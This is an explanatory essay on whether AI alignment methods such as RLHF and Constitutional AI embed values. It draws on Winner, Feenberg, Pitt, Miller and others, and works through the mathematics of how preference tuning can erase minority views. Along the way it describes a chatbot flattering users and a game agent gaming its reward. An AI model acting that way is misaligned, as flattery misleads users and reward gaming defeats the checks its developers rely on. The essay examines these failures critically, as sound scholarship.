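# Philosophy of technology and the values embedded in AI alignment methods

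## How AI models are aligned, and why philosophers doubt that tools are neutral

AI alignment is the effort to make artificial intelligence systems behave as their developers, their users or society want, and an alignment method is any procedure used to do this. The philosophy of technology studies what tools and technical systems are, why people choose one workable design over another, and how these systems affect the people who live with them. Since about 1980, philosophers in this field have argued that a tool's design can carry values and political arrangements, whatever its users intend. Alignment methods are an unusual case for that argument because they have an openly moral purpose, which is to shape how a machine behaves. It is less clear whose values enter, at what point, and whether anyone decided to include them.

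In *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021), Iason Gabriel and Vafa Ghazavi trace the worry behind alignment to Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics (the study of control and feedback in machines and animals). Wiener wrote in 1960 that if people give a purpose to a machine they cannot effectively interrupt, they had better be quite sure it is the purpose they want.

### How developers make an assistant

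An assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude starts as a language model, a program that predicts the next word in a text. In pretraining, the first stage, developers train the program on an enormous body of human writing. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, describe the result as a statistical model of that writing, which estimates how probable long sequences of words are. For example, the legal researcher Caputo (2026) notes in *Alignment as Jurisprudence* that the words "Once upon a" will probably lead to "time".

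The developer's staff decide which texts to collect, which to discard and how often to use the rest in training. The people who wrote the texts mostly have no part in these decisions, although the model draws on their work. Farrell and colleagues say that someone who asks for help with a cover letter is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier job applicants. They add that models tend to be most accurate in situations common in the training data and least accurate in rare ones, so the choice of data already favors some users over others.

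A pretrained model continues text rather than answering questions. Given a question, it may produce five more, because lists of questions are common on the web. It may also produce something harmful when that is the most likely continuation, and Caputo mentions a recipe for anthrax. Developers therefore fine-tune the model, which means training it further on example conversations that each pair a request with the sort of answer they want. Hired writers compose these examples, and other models can produce them too. The developer instructs the writers on how long an answer should be, when to refuse, and whether to give an opinion on a contested matter. These instructions may be the source of some of what users later take for the assistant's character.

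Preference tuning usually comes next. It relies on the fact that people can often tell which of two answers is better even when they could not have written either. The steps run as follows:

- The model produces two or more answers to the same request.
- A rater, who may be a person or another model, marks the better one.
- Engineers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these judgments, so that it gives a score to any answer at all.
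- The main model then goes through reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a program adjusts its behavior to raise a numerical reward. The reward here is the score from the reward model.

When the raters are people, developers call the procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback. Farrell and colleagues estimate that tens of thousands of people rate model outputs. Some newer variants drop the separate reward model and train the main model directly on the raters' judgments.

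The company has more to decide here than at any earlier stage. It recruits the raters, writes their instructions and selects the requests they see. It also needs a rule for combining conflicting judgments, and the mathematics of that rule has consequences for people in the minority. The resulting score is only a proxy for what people want. Gabriel and Ghazavi describe a program that researchers trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, by rewarding it for points. It circled endlessly, crashing into obstacles and collecting points, and never finished the race. A reward model provides a much richer signal than a game score, but it can fail in the same way.

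Some developers also train models on written principles. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, calls its method Constitutional AI. A model criticizes and rewrites its own answers according to a principle, then compares pairs of answers and picks the one that fits a principle better. The developer uses these choices in training as it would a human rater's. Caputo notes that alignment researchers have drawn principles from legal documents such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Selecting the principles is the most visible choice in the process, and anyone can read and criticize them once the company publishes them. The principles still leave some cases open, and Caputo compares this to a judge who finds that precedent supports several rules equally well and must choose between them on grounds such as justice or policy. In training, the model's output settles such cases, and that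 output depends on what the model learned earlier.

Gabriel and Ghazavi borrow a distinction between top-down approaches to machine ethics, which begin from a stated moral theory, and bottom-up approaches, which infer what people value from their behavior or feedback. Training on principles is closer to the first and preference tuning to the second, but the match is loose because the model learns from worked examples in both cases. Designers have to make a moral choice under either approach. They can start from their own moral beliefs, which may be mistaken, or from public principles, which are hard to find, and if they work bottom-up they must decide which people to learn from and justify that decision. Gabriel and Ghazavi give the example of the Moral Machine experiment, which collected the intuitions of millions of people about accidents involving self-driving cars. Participants in some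 countries tended to give more weight to the lives of people of higher status, a view that has little justification even though many people hold it.

Two further methods work without retraining the model. A system prompt is text that the model receives before the user's first message and that the user usually does not see. It can set a role, a tone and a list of subjects to avoid. The developer writes one for its own product, and a bank or school that builds a service on the same model writes another. Filters are separate programs that screen requests or answers and can block them. Their operators decide which categories to block and how suspicious a request must look before the filter blocks it. A stricter setting blocks more harmful requests, but also more harmless ones.

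Throughout this process, developers and sometimes outside testers evaluate the model by giving it questions and tasks. The results help developers decide whether to train it further or release it to the public. Fully assessing complex behavior takes a lot of resources, so testers often use a simpler measure instead. Gabriel and Ghazavi imagine a cleaning robot whose designers check only for visible dirt and never look under anything. Similarly, if testers counted an assistant's refusals of dangerous requests but not its refusals of harmless ones, the assistant would drift toward refusing too much.

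Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov, ran on hand-crafted rules, and an engineer could in principle find the rule responsible for a move. A trained model instead has learned dispositions, which are tendencies it acquired from examples and scores and that no one wrote down as rules. For example, it can learn to flatter users if raters reward flattery a little at a time, even if neither the raters nor their employer intend this.

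### The neutrality thesis

The neutrality thesis holds that technologies carry no values of their own and that only their uses are good or bad. Miller introduces it in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?* with the example of a knife, which can kill a person or peel an orange for someone who is starving. He credits Joseph Pitt, a philosopher in the pragmatist tradition, with the most thorough defense of the thesis. According to Miller, philosophers of technology from several schools widely reject it, but it remains a platitude among the general public and people who develop technology.

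The view that tools are neutral has some appeal when the technology is an alignment method. The same preference tuning that trains a model to refuse requests for weapons could train it to fulfill them if the raters preferred that. A defender of neutrality could therefore argue that all the values come from the raters, their instructions and the firms that deploy the model, and that the training procedure only transmits them.

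The opposing claim is that technologies also have embedded values, which they carry through their design and not only through a particular use. Friedman, Kahn and Borning, in *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, define a value broadly as whatever a person or group considers important in life. Northeastern University's material on value sensitive design grants that computing is a means to human ends but calls the neutral-tool idea at best part of the truth, because software results from many decisions that express the outlook of the people who made them. A defender of neutrality can accept this account of how software is made and still deny that any of that outlook stays in the product. Gabriel and Ghazavi argue that no technology of scale is neutral, in the sense that each makes some outcomes more likely and others less so. Their argument is hard to resist but very broad. It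 applies to nearly every large technology without showing which values any one of them carries, and philosophers still disagree about what it takes for a thing to embody a value.

Preference tuning may embed values through features that stay the same whoever the raters are. Raters choose between answers, which presupposes that one answer is better and that the rater can tell which. The procedure also leaves out the views of people who are affected by the answers but don't rate them.

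Another way to dismiss the subject is to say that only the social or economic system around a technology matters, never the technology itself. Langdon Winner (1980), in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, took this view as seriously as the claim of neutrality. He thought it a useful corrective to the belief that machines develop by their own logic and then mold society to fit. Taken literally, though, the view implies that technical things do not matter at all, and that finding the power holders behind a machine explains everything important about it.

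### Four traditions

Winner, an American political theorist, founded the first tradition with that essay. By politics he meant arrangements of power and authority among people, and the activities within them. He argued that technologies can embody such arrangements in two ways. A design can settle a dispute, as the low bridges over Long Island's parkways supposedly did by keeping out buses and their poorer, often Black passengers, though historians have since contested the story. A technology can also require a particular political relationship, or at least be strongly compatible with it. His clearest example is the atom bomb, which requires a strict chain of command under any government. Political effects can also be unintended. Nobody designed California's mechanical tomato harvester to reduce the number of tomato growers, but it fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in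 1973. Winner's central question is what arrangement of power people accept when they accept a technology.

Value sensitive design, which the computer scientist Batya Friedman and her colleagues began developing in the early 1990s, is both a theory and a method. It is meant to help designers account for human values throughout their work rather than as an afterthought. Designers carry out three kinds of investigation, repeating them and using each to correct the others. In conceptual investigations they identify who has a stake and which values are involved, in empirical ones they study what those people think and do, and in technical ones they examine what a given mechanism helps or hinders. Stakeholders include people who never use the system but are affected by it. In an early project, the researchers compared web browsers from 1995 and 1999 against criteria for informed consent. They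 found that browsers from both years accepted all cookies, the small files that sites use to recognize visitors, by default. They then redesigned a browser to show cookies as they arrived.

Andrew Feenberg developed the critical theory of technology, drawing on Marxist social thought and especially on Herbert Marcuse. His book of that name appeared in 1991. In *Democratic Rationalization*, a later version of a 1992 essay, he describes technology as neither determining nor neutral, and asks whose interests are built into technical standards and how the people left out can change them. He calls a standard with such interests built into it a technical code. His example is American steamboat boilers. Some 5,000 people died in steamboat accidents between the first official inquiry in 1816 and effective legislation in 1852, while owners protested at the cost of safer designs. Once the law required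 thicker walls and safety valves, people came to see those features as part of what a boiler is, rather than as a cost of safety. Feenberg calls such changes democratic rationalization when the people whom a technology affects force them through and widen the interests it serves.

The fourth tradition, the study of scripts and mediation, looks at what happens when people use an object. Madeleine Akrich, a French sociologist, introduced the idea of the script in a 1992 chapter. *Notes on "The De-scription of Technical Objects"*, a reader's digest of that chapter, quotes her as saying that designers imagine users with particular tastes, skills and motives and write that picture into the object. The script is the set of actions and roles that the object then assigns to real users. Her colleague Bruno Latour wrote about moral delegation, in which an object takes over a moral task from a person,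 as a speed bump does from a police officer. He also argued that people and tools change each other. In his best-known example, retold in a FutureLearn course, an angry person with a gun is a different agent from the same person without one. The Dutch philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek developed this into a theory of mediation, in which technologies shape what users perceive, decide and do. Miller is sympathetic to the theory but cautious, because it relies on descriptions of experience and experiences differ. In his own case, the rifle he carried for about three years of military service felt like a heavy broomstick.

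The four agree that tools are not neutral, but they agree on little else. Winner takes seriously the possibility that some technologies require central control, whereas Feenberg thinks that hierarchy in technical systems is not inevitable and can be changed through redesign. Friedman addresses designers who want to do better, while Feenberg puts more hope in outsiders who force designers to do better. These differences matter for alignment because a few companies design the models and nearly everyone else is an outsider.

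Anyone who brings these traditions to alignment can put the same questions to each:

- What does it predict about alignment methods?
- What does it recommend that developers or the public do?
- Does it still hold when the behavior of a system is learned?

The literature that applies these ideas to alignment is young. Brey (2009) brought embedded values into computer ethics, and Gabriel and Ghazavi trace value sensitive design's interest in AI back to 1992, but their 2021 chapter, which uses Winner and value sensitive design to think about alignment, came four decades after Winner's essay. The founders wrote about bridges, boilers and browsers before developers applied preference tuning to language models. Calling a rater's handbook a technical code, or a chatbot's default manner a script, therefore extends an argument to a case its author did not discuss. The extension may fail, most plausibly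 for learned behavior. Gabriel and Ghazavi observe that one can ask at most whether somebody designed a car or a transport system with compassion, whereas one can also ask whether an AI system is itself compassionate, which is a question about how it would act across many circumstances, including ones that nobody foresaw.

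## What it takes for a technology to embody a value

Whether an alignment method can embody values depends on what it takes for any technology to embody one, and philosophers have given incompatible answers. To compare them, suppose a company trains a chatbot to be helpful, and it also learns to flatter users, which nobody asked for, because raters slightly prefer praise. When a user shows it a weak business plan, it calls the plan excellent. (OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT in 2025 because of similar behavior.) The flattery may be a disvalue that the company built into the model, or it may only be a side effect of training. Which of these it is affects who is responsible for it.

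### Pitt's case for neutrality

Joseph Pitt defends the neutrality thesis in a chapter of the 2014 collection *The Moral Status of Technical Artefacts*, edited by Kroes and Verbeek. He accepts that people build things with ends in mind, but denies that those ends remain in the thing. He defines a value as a person's or group's endorsement of a preferred state of affairs, which motivates them to act. By this definition, a gun or a bridge can't have values, because it can't endorse anything or be motivated to act. Pitt admits that settling the question by definition would be cheating, so he offers further arguments.

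One objection is about where the value is located. Winner claimed that Robert Moses built his prejudice into the low overpasses on Long Island. Pitt imagines an engineering drawing of an overpass, with one number for its height and others for features such as the depth of the roadbed. He sees no principled way to call the height a human value and the depth a measurement. He can't find the value in the bricks and pavement either, and concludes that talk of embodied values is only metaphorical. He also asks whose value it would be. His own university's football stadium could stand for prestige to the president and for a professional career to the players.

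Pitt puts more weight on an argument about how many values would be involved. Every human decision involves values, he says, even a scientist's choice of which hypothesis to test, and a complicated product results from many decisions by designers, managers and marketing staff. If artifacts could embody values at all, each would embody so many that nobody could tell them apart, and saying that it embodies values would be uninformative. This conclusion is weaker than the strict neutrality thesis because it allows that artifacts might embody values.

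On Pitt's view, the chatbot embodies neither helpfulness nor flattery. The raters liked praise and the company relied on their ratings, and both are facts about people. Pitt suspects that some people deny that technology is neutral to escape responsibility for their actions. If a car's brakes fail and the car hits a child, he blames either the owner who neglected the brakes or the people who installed or inspected them. A similar search for who is responsible for the chatbot's flattery would lead to the staff who wrote the rating instructions and those who tested the model before release. It is sensible to look there, but the search may not find anyone at fault, because each rater may have followed the instructions and no single rating produced the flattery.

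### Miller's reply

Miller reconstructs Pitt's reasoning as follows:

- If artifacts embody values in a non-trivial sense, people must be able to identify those values empirically from the artifacts.
- People cannot identify values in this way.
- Therefore artifacts embody values only trivially, or not at all.

Miller rejects both premises. The first confuses whether a value is present with whether anyone can detect it. Some designs work partly because people overlook them, such as city benches with high bars between the seats, which stop homeless people from sleeping on them. He thinks Pitt reaches this premise partly by defining values as motives, and he offers a different definition. For Miller, a value is any basis for ranking some states of affairs above others, according to what people want, what they care about or how things ought to be. Someone can value excellence in archery without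 wanting to practice or watch it. This definition allows material objects to carry values.

Miller responds to the other premise by pointing out that people do sometimes identify values in artifacts. For example, the design documents for a computer game that taught girls to program listed autonomy and gender equity as guiding values. In other cases the evidence is the artifact's physical features, and Miller proposes a sufficient condition for these cases. An artifact embodies a value if it has a value-laden function, if it needs certain physical features to perform that function effectively, and if those features have no other reasonable justification. In his example, a phone's image processor would embody social and aesthetic values if some of its hardware were useful only for making people look more attractive in selfies.

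Miller compares values to money to explain whose value an artifact embodies. A piece of paper is a five-dollar bill because people share a belief that it is, so its status doesn't depend on one person's opinion, and a few doubters don't change it. He also answers the objection that his view is trivial by pointing out that artifacts last, so the values in them go on having effects that the designers and builders no longer control.

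Preference tuning gives Miller a better example than bridges do. A reward model ranks answers by how much people would prefer them, which is close to his definition of a value. An engineer can also test a reward model for a value in a way that Pitt's drawing does not allow. The test uses pairs of answers that differ only in how much they praise the user. If the more flattering answer consistently scores higher, the reward model has a preference for praise, whatever the raters now think.

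The finished chatbot is harder to judge by Miller's sufficient condition. The learned parameters that produce the flattery probably also help to produce politeness and encouragement, which have other justifications. The condition would be easier to meet if the company had added a separate component whose only use was to praise people. The condition is not necessary, though, so a chatbot that fails it could still embody flattery. Miller denies that embedded values relieve technologists of responsibility, so he can accept Pitt's concern about excuses without accepting that technology is value-neutral.

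### Designing for a value

Kroes and van de Poel (2014), in *Can technology embody values?*, a chapter of the same collection, reject neutrality but give a central place to the designer's purpose. They first set aside usefulness, or instrumental value, because defenders of neutrality accept that tools are useful. They also doubt that usefulness is a real value, since a knife's being good for cutting gives nobody a reason to cut. They conclude that an artifact can embody a final value, meaning something worth having for its own sake, such as safety, but that this value is extrinsic, meaning it depends on the artifact's relations to other things. A physical object counts as a tool only in relation to people's intentions, so any value it has as a tool depends partly on those intentions too.

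On their account, an artifact embodies a value if three things are true:

- Its designers designed it for that value.
- Its designed properties can achieve the value, or contribute to it, in appropriate circumstances.
- They can do so because the designers designed it for that value.

A sea dike embodies safety because its function is to protect people from floods and engineers design it to do so. An ordinary bread knife may contribute to someone's health, but it does not embody health, because nobody designed it for that. A technology can also embody a value through a side effect, if its designers intended that effect. Excluding people is not the function of an overpass, but if Langdon Winner's disputed story is true, Robert Moses kept overpasses low for that purpose, and they embody racism. Good intentions are not enough, however. A pacemaker that is likely to kill patients does not embody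 concern for their lives, even if its designers meant to save them.

Kroes and van de Poel separate three values that people easily confuse. The intended value is what the designers hope to achieve, the embodied value is what they succeed in designing into the artifact, and the realized value is what results in practice. A speed bump embodies traffic safety even if somebody puts it on a racetrack, where drivers take it as fast as they can. To find the embodied value, Kroes and van de Poel suggest looking at what happens when people use the artifact properly. They admit that this test can mislead, because proper use may produce different values in different settings, and because designers can describe proper use unrealistically.

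In the chatbot case, the company intended the model to be helpful. The model embodies helpfulness if people who use it properly do get help, and if they get it because of how the company designed the training. Flattery is a realized disvalue that nobody intended. The 2014 chapter leaves open whether the model embodies it, because a footnote describes the conditions as sufficient but not necessarily necessary. When van de Poel later applied the account to AI, he required both that the designers intend the value and that the system contribute to it. On that stricter version, the flattery is a side effect.

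Flattery can also keep the model from embodying helpfulness. A user who puts savings into a bad plan because the model praised it has not received help. If this happens often enough in normal use, the model, like the faulty pacemaker, does not embody the value its developers intended.

### Affordances instead of intentions

The philosopher Michael Klenk objects that embodied values are hard to discover if they depend on designers' intentions. Nobody can observe an intention, and the finished object is poor evidence of one. A designer may have chosen wood because it was cheap, local or smooth to the touch. Design documents help, but a second manufacturer can copy a prototype exactly and record different aims. The two objects would then embody different values, although no physical test could tell them apart.

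Klenk also objects that the account fixes an artifact's values when it is designed, whatever people later do with it. People find new uses for things, such as using portable cassette players for religious sermons, and he thinks an artifact's value can change as a result. The account also leaves open whose intentions count when several designers' intentions conflict.

Klenk's alternative starts from affordances, a concept from ecological psychology. For Klenk, an artifact affords an action when it makes that action more likely in given circumstances. Affordances depend on the artifact's own features and on things outside it, including how people respond to it. Klenk argues that such properties can be valuable for their own sake. Since artifacts have affordances, he concludes, they can embody values whether or not their designers had those values in mind.

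On Klenk's account, the model does embody flattery's disvalue if its praise makes people likelier to do things they have good reason to avoid, such as investing in the weak plan. Evidence would have to come from comparing what users do after reading flattering answers and plainer ones, with no need to establish the company's motive. His point about copies also applies to language models. If a developer publishes the learned numbers that make up a model, another company can run an identical copy for a different purpose. The copy will flatter people to the same degree if its users and instructions are similar, so it would be odd to say that only one of the two embodies flattery.

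Van de Poel replies that an account without intentions attributes too many values to artifacts. A bread knife would embody killing because it can kill, and nearly every object would embody the disvalue of every possible misuse. Klenk can partly answer this because he requires an artifact to make an action more likely, and most misuse is rare. But that requirement needs a baseline. A flattering chatbot may make a bad investment more likely than a candid adviser would, but less likely than an even more enthusiastic friend would, and someone has to decide which comparison matters. Klenk's account also doesn't identify who did wrong. To blame the company, one would need to add that it could have foreseen the flattery or failed to look for it.

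### Values in an AI system as a whole

Van de Poel answers some of these objections by treating design as continuing after release. He considers a recommender system, a program that suggests things to watch or read, whose designers wanted only to serve their customers. Suppose it systematically traps people in filter bubbles, where they mostly see views like their own. He denies that the system embodies untruth or disrespect, since nobody designed it for either. But once the harm is systematic, the designers, and sometimes the users, have an obligation to redesign the system, even if nobody intended the harm. Until they do, he prefers to say that the system fails to embody certain positive values.

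On this account, the chatbot fails to embody honesty, and the company must act once the pattern is clear. This seems reasonable for the period just after release. The case is less clear if the company learns about the flattery, finds that it brings users back, and keeps it for that reason. Van de Poel allows that an unintended value can become embodied when people redesign an artifact, and that they can redesign it by changing the plan for its use without changing the object. By the same reasoning, flattery that began as a side effect could become embodied even if the model stays exactly the same, so it would matter what the company knew and when.

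He also argues that the analysis should look beyond the model. An AI system is a sociotechnical system, meaning it depends on people and social rules as well as hardware. He divides it into five kinds of component, and the last column of this table applies his division to the chatbot.

| Component | What it is | In the chatbot service |
|---|---|---|
| Technical artifacts | Objects that people designed for a use | Servers, phones |
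| Human agents | Users, operators and designers | Customers, raters, engineers |
| Institutions | Formal and informal rules for people | Rating instructions, terms of use |
| Artificial agents | Programs that act and adapt with some autonomy | The language model |
| Technical norms | Rules in code that govern artificial agents | Filters, coded limits on what the model may do |

Humans have values and can embed them in other things, but van de Poel thinks it is a category mistake to say that humans embody values. Artificial agents can embody values but cannot embed them, because on his view they have no intentions. They can also adapt until they no longer serve a value they once embodied, which he calls disembodying it. A whole system embodies a value if it promotes that value because of components that people designed for that value, even if some of its other components don't embody it.

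This gives the company more places to intervene. It could rewrite the rating instructions so that raters mark down empty praise, or add a program that checks feedback on users' work before the users see it. Van de Poel thinks research concentrates too much on building ethics into artificial agents, and suggests that it may sometimes be better to build ethics into the norms around them. Some of those norms could be made unchangeable, so that the system cannot lose them as it adapts. He still wants people to keep monitoring and redesigning the system.

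His treatment of learning is harder to apply. He says that agents that acquire their values from their environment, rather than from a moral theory their designers supply, embody no values at first and may pick up bad ones. A chatbot learns from raters, but the company arranges the ratings to make it helpful. Helpfulness therefore looks designed and flattery does not, even though the same training produced both. That distinction may be fair for judging the company's motives, but it seems arbitrary as a description of the model, because both tendencies are in the same learned parameters and both affect users.

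Experiments have found other dispositions in models, besides flattery, that developers did not intend, and these raise the same difficulty. Van de Poel himself argues in *AI, Control and Unintended Consequences* that self-learning AI systems are harder to control than traditional sociotechnical systems and more prone to unintended consequences. If so, an account that excludes unintended tendencies will leave out much of what people want to know about a model.

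### Values measured in a model's answers

Some empirical work on language models defines their values without mentioning designers. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) define a model's values as a hidden, stable structure of preferences that shows in its subjective judgments across many contexts. They put 150,000 queries covering 625 scenarios to each of 106 models and compared the answers with those of about 95,000 people in the World Values Survey. Because a model's answers vary when the same question is repeated, they recorded a distribution of answers for each model. They report that advanced models cluster tightly instead of reproducing the diversity of human values, and attribute this to current alignment practice.

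Such a stable pattern would support Miller's view, because it suggests that people can identify values in a model empirically. It would not satisfy van de Poel's stricter conditions, since a pattern can be stable even if no one designed it. Klenk would need evidence that the pattern makes some actions more likely.

Part of the evidence for stability is also weaker than the rest. Zhang and colleagues draw on a task in which GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 had to predict the emoji in a social media post. The models' answers varied but tended to return to the same wrong ones. The researchers take this as a sign of an underlying preference, but it could equally mean that the models are bad at predicting emoji.

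Flattery would count as one of the chatbot's values under Zhang and colleagues' definition if it were stable across contexts. An opinion survey could easily miss it, because a model that agrees with whoever is asking will give a conservative answer to one user and a liberal answer to the next. Its opinions will look unstable even though its tendency to agree is steady. To find that tendency, a tester has to keep the question the same and change what the user appears to believe.

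## How preference tuning settles disagreements between people

Raters sometimes disagree about answers because they want different things. Suppose a user asks whether to confront his father about an unpaid loan. Answer A tells him to raise it plainly, and answer B tells him to be patient for the sake of the family. If 60% of raters prefer A and 40% prefer B, the developer still has to train one model, and the training determines how often that model gives each kind of advice.

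Winner thought that artifacts have politics in two ways. Preference tuning resembles the simpler one, in which a design settles an issue in a community. His examples differ a good deal in how far anyone intended the result.

### Winner's cases

Winner took the story of the Long Island overpasses from Robert Caro's 1974 biography of Robert Moses, who built New York's roads and parks from the 1920s to the 1970s. There were about two hundred overpasses, some with as little as nine feet of clearance at the curb, too low for the twelve-foot buses of the time. Winner says Moses wanted to reserve the parkways and Jones Beach, his celebrated public park, for white car owners. Moses also vetoed a railroad extension to the beach. If this is right, the overpasses continued to limit who could reach the park long after Moses had lost his political allies.

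The next case also involves intent. In the mid-1880s Cyrus McCormick II added pneumatic molding machines to the foundry of his reaper factory in Chicago, at an estimated cost of $500,000. The machines made worse castings than the old process and cost more to run. Winner, following the historian Robert Ozanne, explains the purchase by McCormick's fight with the National Union of Iron Molders. Unskilled workers could operate the machines, so McCormick could get rid of the skilled men who had organized the union. He abandoned the machines after three years, by which time he had destroyed the union. His plan depended on a feature of the machines, which was that they did not need skilled molders. That remains true even though a defender of neutrality could say that this is a story about a purchase, since nothing suggests that the machines' inventors had unions in mind.

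Winner thought a design could have political effects that nobody actively intended. In the 1970s, disabled Americans pointed out how many buses, buildings, sidewalks and plumbing fixtures they could not use, and how this kept them out of public life. He attributed those designs to long neglect.

The mechanical tomato harvester is his most interesting case. Researchers at the University of California began developing it in the late 1940s. It cuts the plants and shakes off the fruit in a single pass, where crews of pickers used to go through a field three or four times. Because the machine handles tomatoes roughly, researchers bred harder, less tasty ones. The harvester lowered the cost of harvesting by about five to seven dollars a ton, but each machine cost more than $50,000, which only large growers could afford. By 1973, only about 600 of some 4,000 growers remained, although the total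 crop had increased. By the late 1970s, mechanization had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs.

Farmworkers and others sued the university for spending tax money on research that benefited a handful of private interests. The university replied that by this reasoning it would have to give up all research with any practical application. William Friedland and Amy Barton, who studied the controversy, concluded that the developers did not want to concentrate the industry. Winner compares the situation to a deck of cards stacked in advance. He argues that agricultural research had favored large agribusiness for decades, so each technical success was likely to help the same people.

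He also distinguishes the decision to adopt a technology from later decisions about its features, which can matter just as much but tend to look innocuous. For example, adding electronic sorters to a harvester that already worked further changed how the machine affected wealth and power in California farming.

### The dispute over the bridges

The most famous of these cases, the bridges, has the weakest evidence. In *Do Politics have Artefacts?*, the sociologist Bernward Joerges (1999) traced the claim about Moses's motive to two conversations in Caro's book and found no earlier source. One was with Sidney Shapiro, an engineer who had worked for Moses, and the other was with Lee Koppelman, a regional planner who remembered noticing the low bridges and measuring one with a yardstick.

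Joerges also argued that the bridges could not have had the effect Winner claimed. American parkways generally excluded trucks, buses and other commercial vehicles, so Moses could hardly have allowed buses on his even if he had wanted to. Joerges knew of only one exception, the road from Washington to Mount Vernon. Black New Yorkers could also reach the Long Island beaches by railroad or by a dense network of ordinary roads. Jones Beach stayed white anyway, which suggests that other things kept them away. Joerges quotes a 1951 report in which Moses himself blamed an 80-cent one-way fare for sending low-income families to overcrowded Coney Island.

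Woolgar and Cooper (1999) replied in *Do artefacts have ambivalence?*, published in the same issue of the journal. According to a post on the mailing list of SIGCIS, a group of historians of computing, they printed a bus timetable at the end and had discussed publishing it alone as the shortest definitive refutation ever. Their case did not depend on the timetable. They treated the bridge story as an urban legend that changes with each telling and that no document will ever settle, and they thought artifacts too ambivalent for anyone to read one political meaning from them. According to another SIGCIS post, some scholars took this as a refusal to answer the question, and others as a useful reminder of how rarely historians find conclusive proof. Joerges (1999) responded in *Scams cannot be busted*, denying that his argument had ever depended on Moses's intentions. He objected that Winner's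 claim is doubtful for any artifact, not only for these bridges.

In 2017 Thomas Campanella, a historian of city planning at Cornell, improved on earlier measurements by comparing the 20 original bridges on Moses's Southern State Parkway with 20 on three slightly older parkways north of the city. *The low-down on Robert Moses and the Southern State* (Braverman, 2017) quotes his average clearances, which were 2.73 meters on the eastbound side of the Southern State and 2.94, 3.08 and 3.13 meters on the other parkways. Campanella, who had doubted the story, concluded that Shapiro was probably right. But he accepts part of Joerges's case. NYC Urbanism's *Robert Moses' Low Parkway Bridges* quotes him as saying that the ban on commercial vehicles protected the look of the parkways and had nothing to do with race.

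The measurements show that Moses built unusually low overpasses, but they are weaker evidence that the extra lowness kept anyone out. A twelve-foot bus (about 3.66 meters) was too tall for the average clearance on any of the four parkways, although an arch leaves more room over the middle of the road. Buses also ran to the beach by other routes. The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, cites a company's summer 1937 schedule with several daily routes from Flushing, Queens, that avoided the parkway overpasses. Bruno Latour (2022) concluded that it is always difficult to infer a designer's intention from a design. He thought that Moses had openly planned to keep out trucks, and that the charge about buses full of Black passengers was ideology.

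Joerges thinks that things have little power through their form, and that what matters is who has the authority to say how people may use them. He thinks one can show only rarely, and in trivial ways, that a constraint comes from a building's form. This seems right about the parkways, where a legal ban would have stopped buses whatever the height of the bridges. It is much less convincing about the buildings that disabled people could not enter, because permission to use a staircase doesn't help someone in a wheelchair, and the exclusion is not trivial. The harvester example also holds up against his argument, since the machine's effects on small growers followed from its size and price, whatever anyone intended.

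The dispute therefore does not refute Winner's general claim. We can apply it better by asking whether the design itself decides the matter or a separate rule had already decided it.

### How a 60–40 split becomes 98–2

Philosophers have already applied the example of the bridges to software. Longo and Coeckelbergh (2026), for example, reinterpret the case using Hannah Arendt's political thought and then discuss social media algorithms. We can be more exact about preference tuning, because the step that combines people's judgments is an equation.

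Developers usually turn comparisons into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It assumes that every answer has a score, r, and that the chance of a rater preferring A to B depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A over B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a larger gap between the scores moves the probability closer to 0% or 100%. To fit the advice about the father's loan, the reward model needs a gap that gives 60%. The gap is the natural logarithm of the odds, which are 0.6 to 0.4, or 1.5, so it is ln(1.5), or about 0.405.

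The next step is reinforcement learning. Developers look for a model with a high average score, but they subtract a penalty for moving away from the model they started with. A number called β sets the weight of this penalty. If π is the tuned model's probability of giving an answer and π_ref is the starting model's, the training tries to maximize

average of r − β × average of ln(π / π_ref), with both averages taken over the tuned model's answers.

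At the maximum, moving a little probability from one answer to another cannot improve the total. This requires r − β ln(π / π_ref) to be the same for every answer, and rearranging gives the tuned model's policy, meaning its probabilities for different answers:

π is proportional to π_ref × exp(r / β)

Direct preference optimization, the best-known variant without a reward model, relies on the same formula.

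Suppose the starting model gives A and B equally often. After tuning, the odds of A over B are exp(0.405 / β), which is 1.5 raised to the power 1/β. The same 60–40 split among raters can then produce quite different models:

| β | Model gives A | Model gives B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 45% |
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 31% |
| 0.2 | 88% | 12% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 2% |

The choice of β can determine whether a minority view survives. The model reproduces the division among the raters when β is 1, but the minority's advice almost disappears when β is 0.1, even though no rater has changed their mind. Only the ratio of the scores to β matters, so doubling all the scores has the same effect as halving β.

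Developers have a technical reason to care about β. A reward model is reliable only for answers similar to those it learned from. If the penalty is too weak, the main model can drift toward strange answers that score well but people would dislike, much as the boat-racing program collected points without finishing the race. An engineer who adjusts β to prevent this may never think about families and loans. In that respect, β is more like the tomato harvester than the bridges, because its political effect comes from a decision people made for other reasons.

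The comparison with the harvester also extends to the benefits. If users divide as the raters do, then with β at 1, users in the majority get their preferred answer 60% of the time and users in the minority 40% of the time, so the model satisfies 52% of users overall. With β at 0.1, it satisfies almost 60%, and a developer who measures only average satisfaction will choose that setting. All of the loss falls on the minority, who now get their preferred answer about 2% of the time.

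The result also depends on the starting model. If it gives B four times as often as A, perhaps because patience is the more common advice in the texts it learned from, then tuning with β at 1 leaves A at only 27%. With β at 0.1, A still rises to about 94%. A high β is therefore not neutral between the raters, because it gives more weight to whatever the starting model already did, and so to the people who wrote and selected its training texts.

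The minority can also lose before anyone sets β, when the developer decides how to record several people's judgments of the same pair for the reward model. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Steve Coyne, 2026) distinguishes a binary measure, which records only that A won, from a scalar one, which keeps the percentage who chose A. If the developer records only the winner, the reward model's training data shows A winning every time. No finite gap between the rewards for A and B gives a probability of exactly 100%, so the fitted gap keeps growing until something else in the training stops it. The tuned model would then give A nearly always, even with β at 1.

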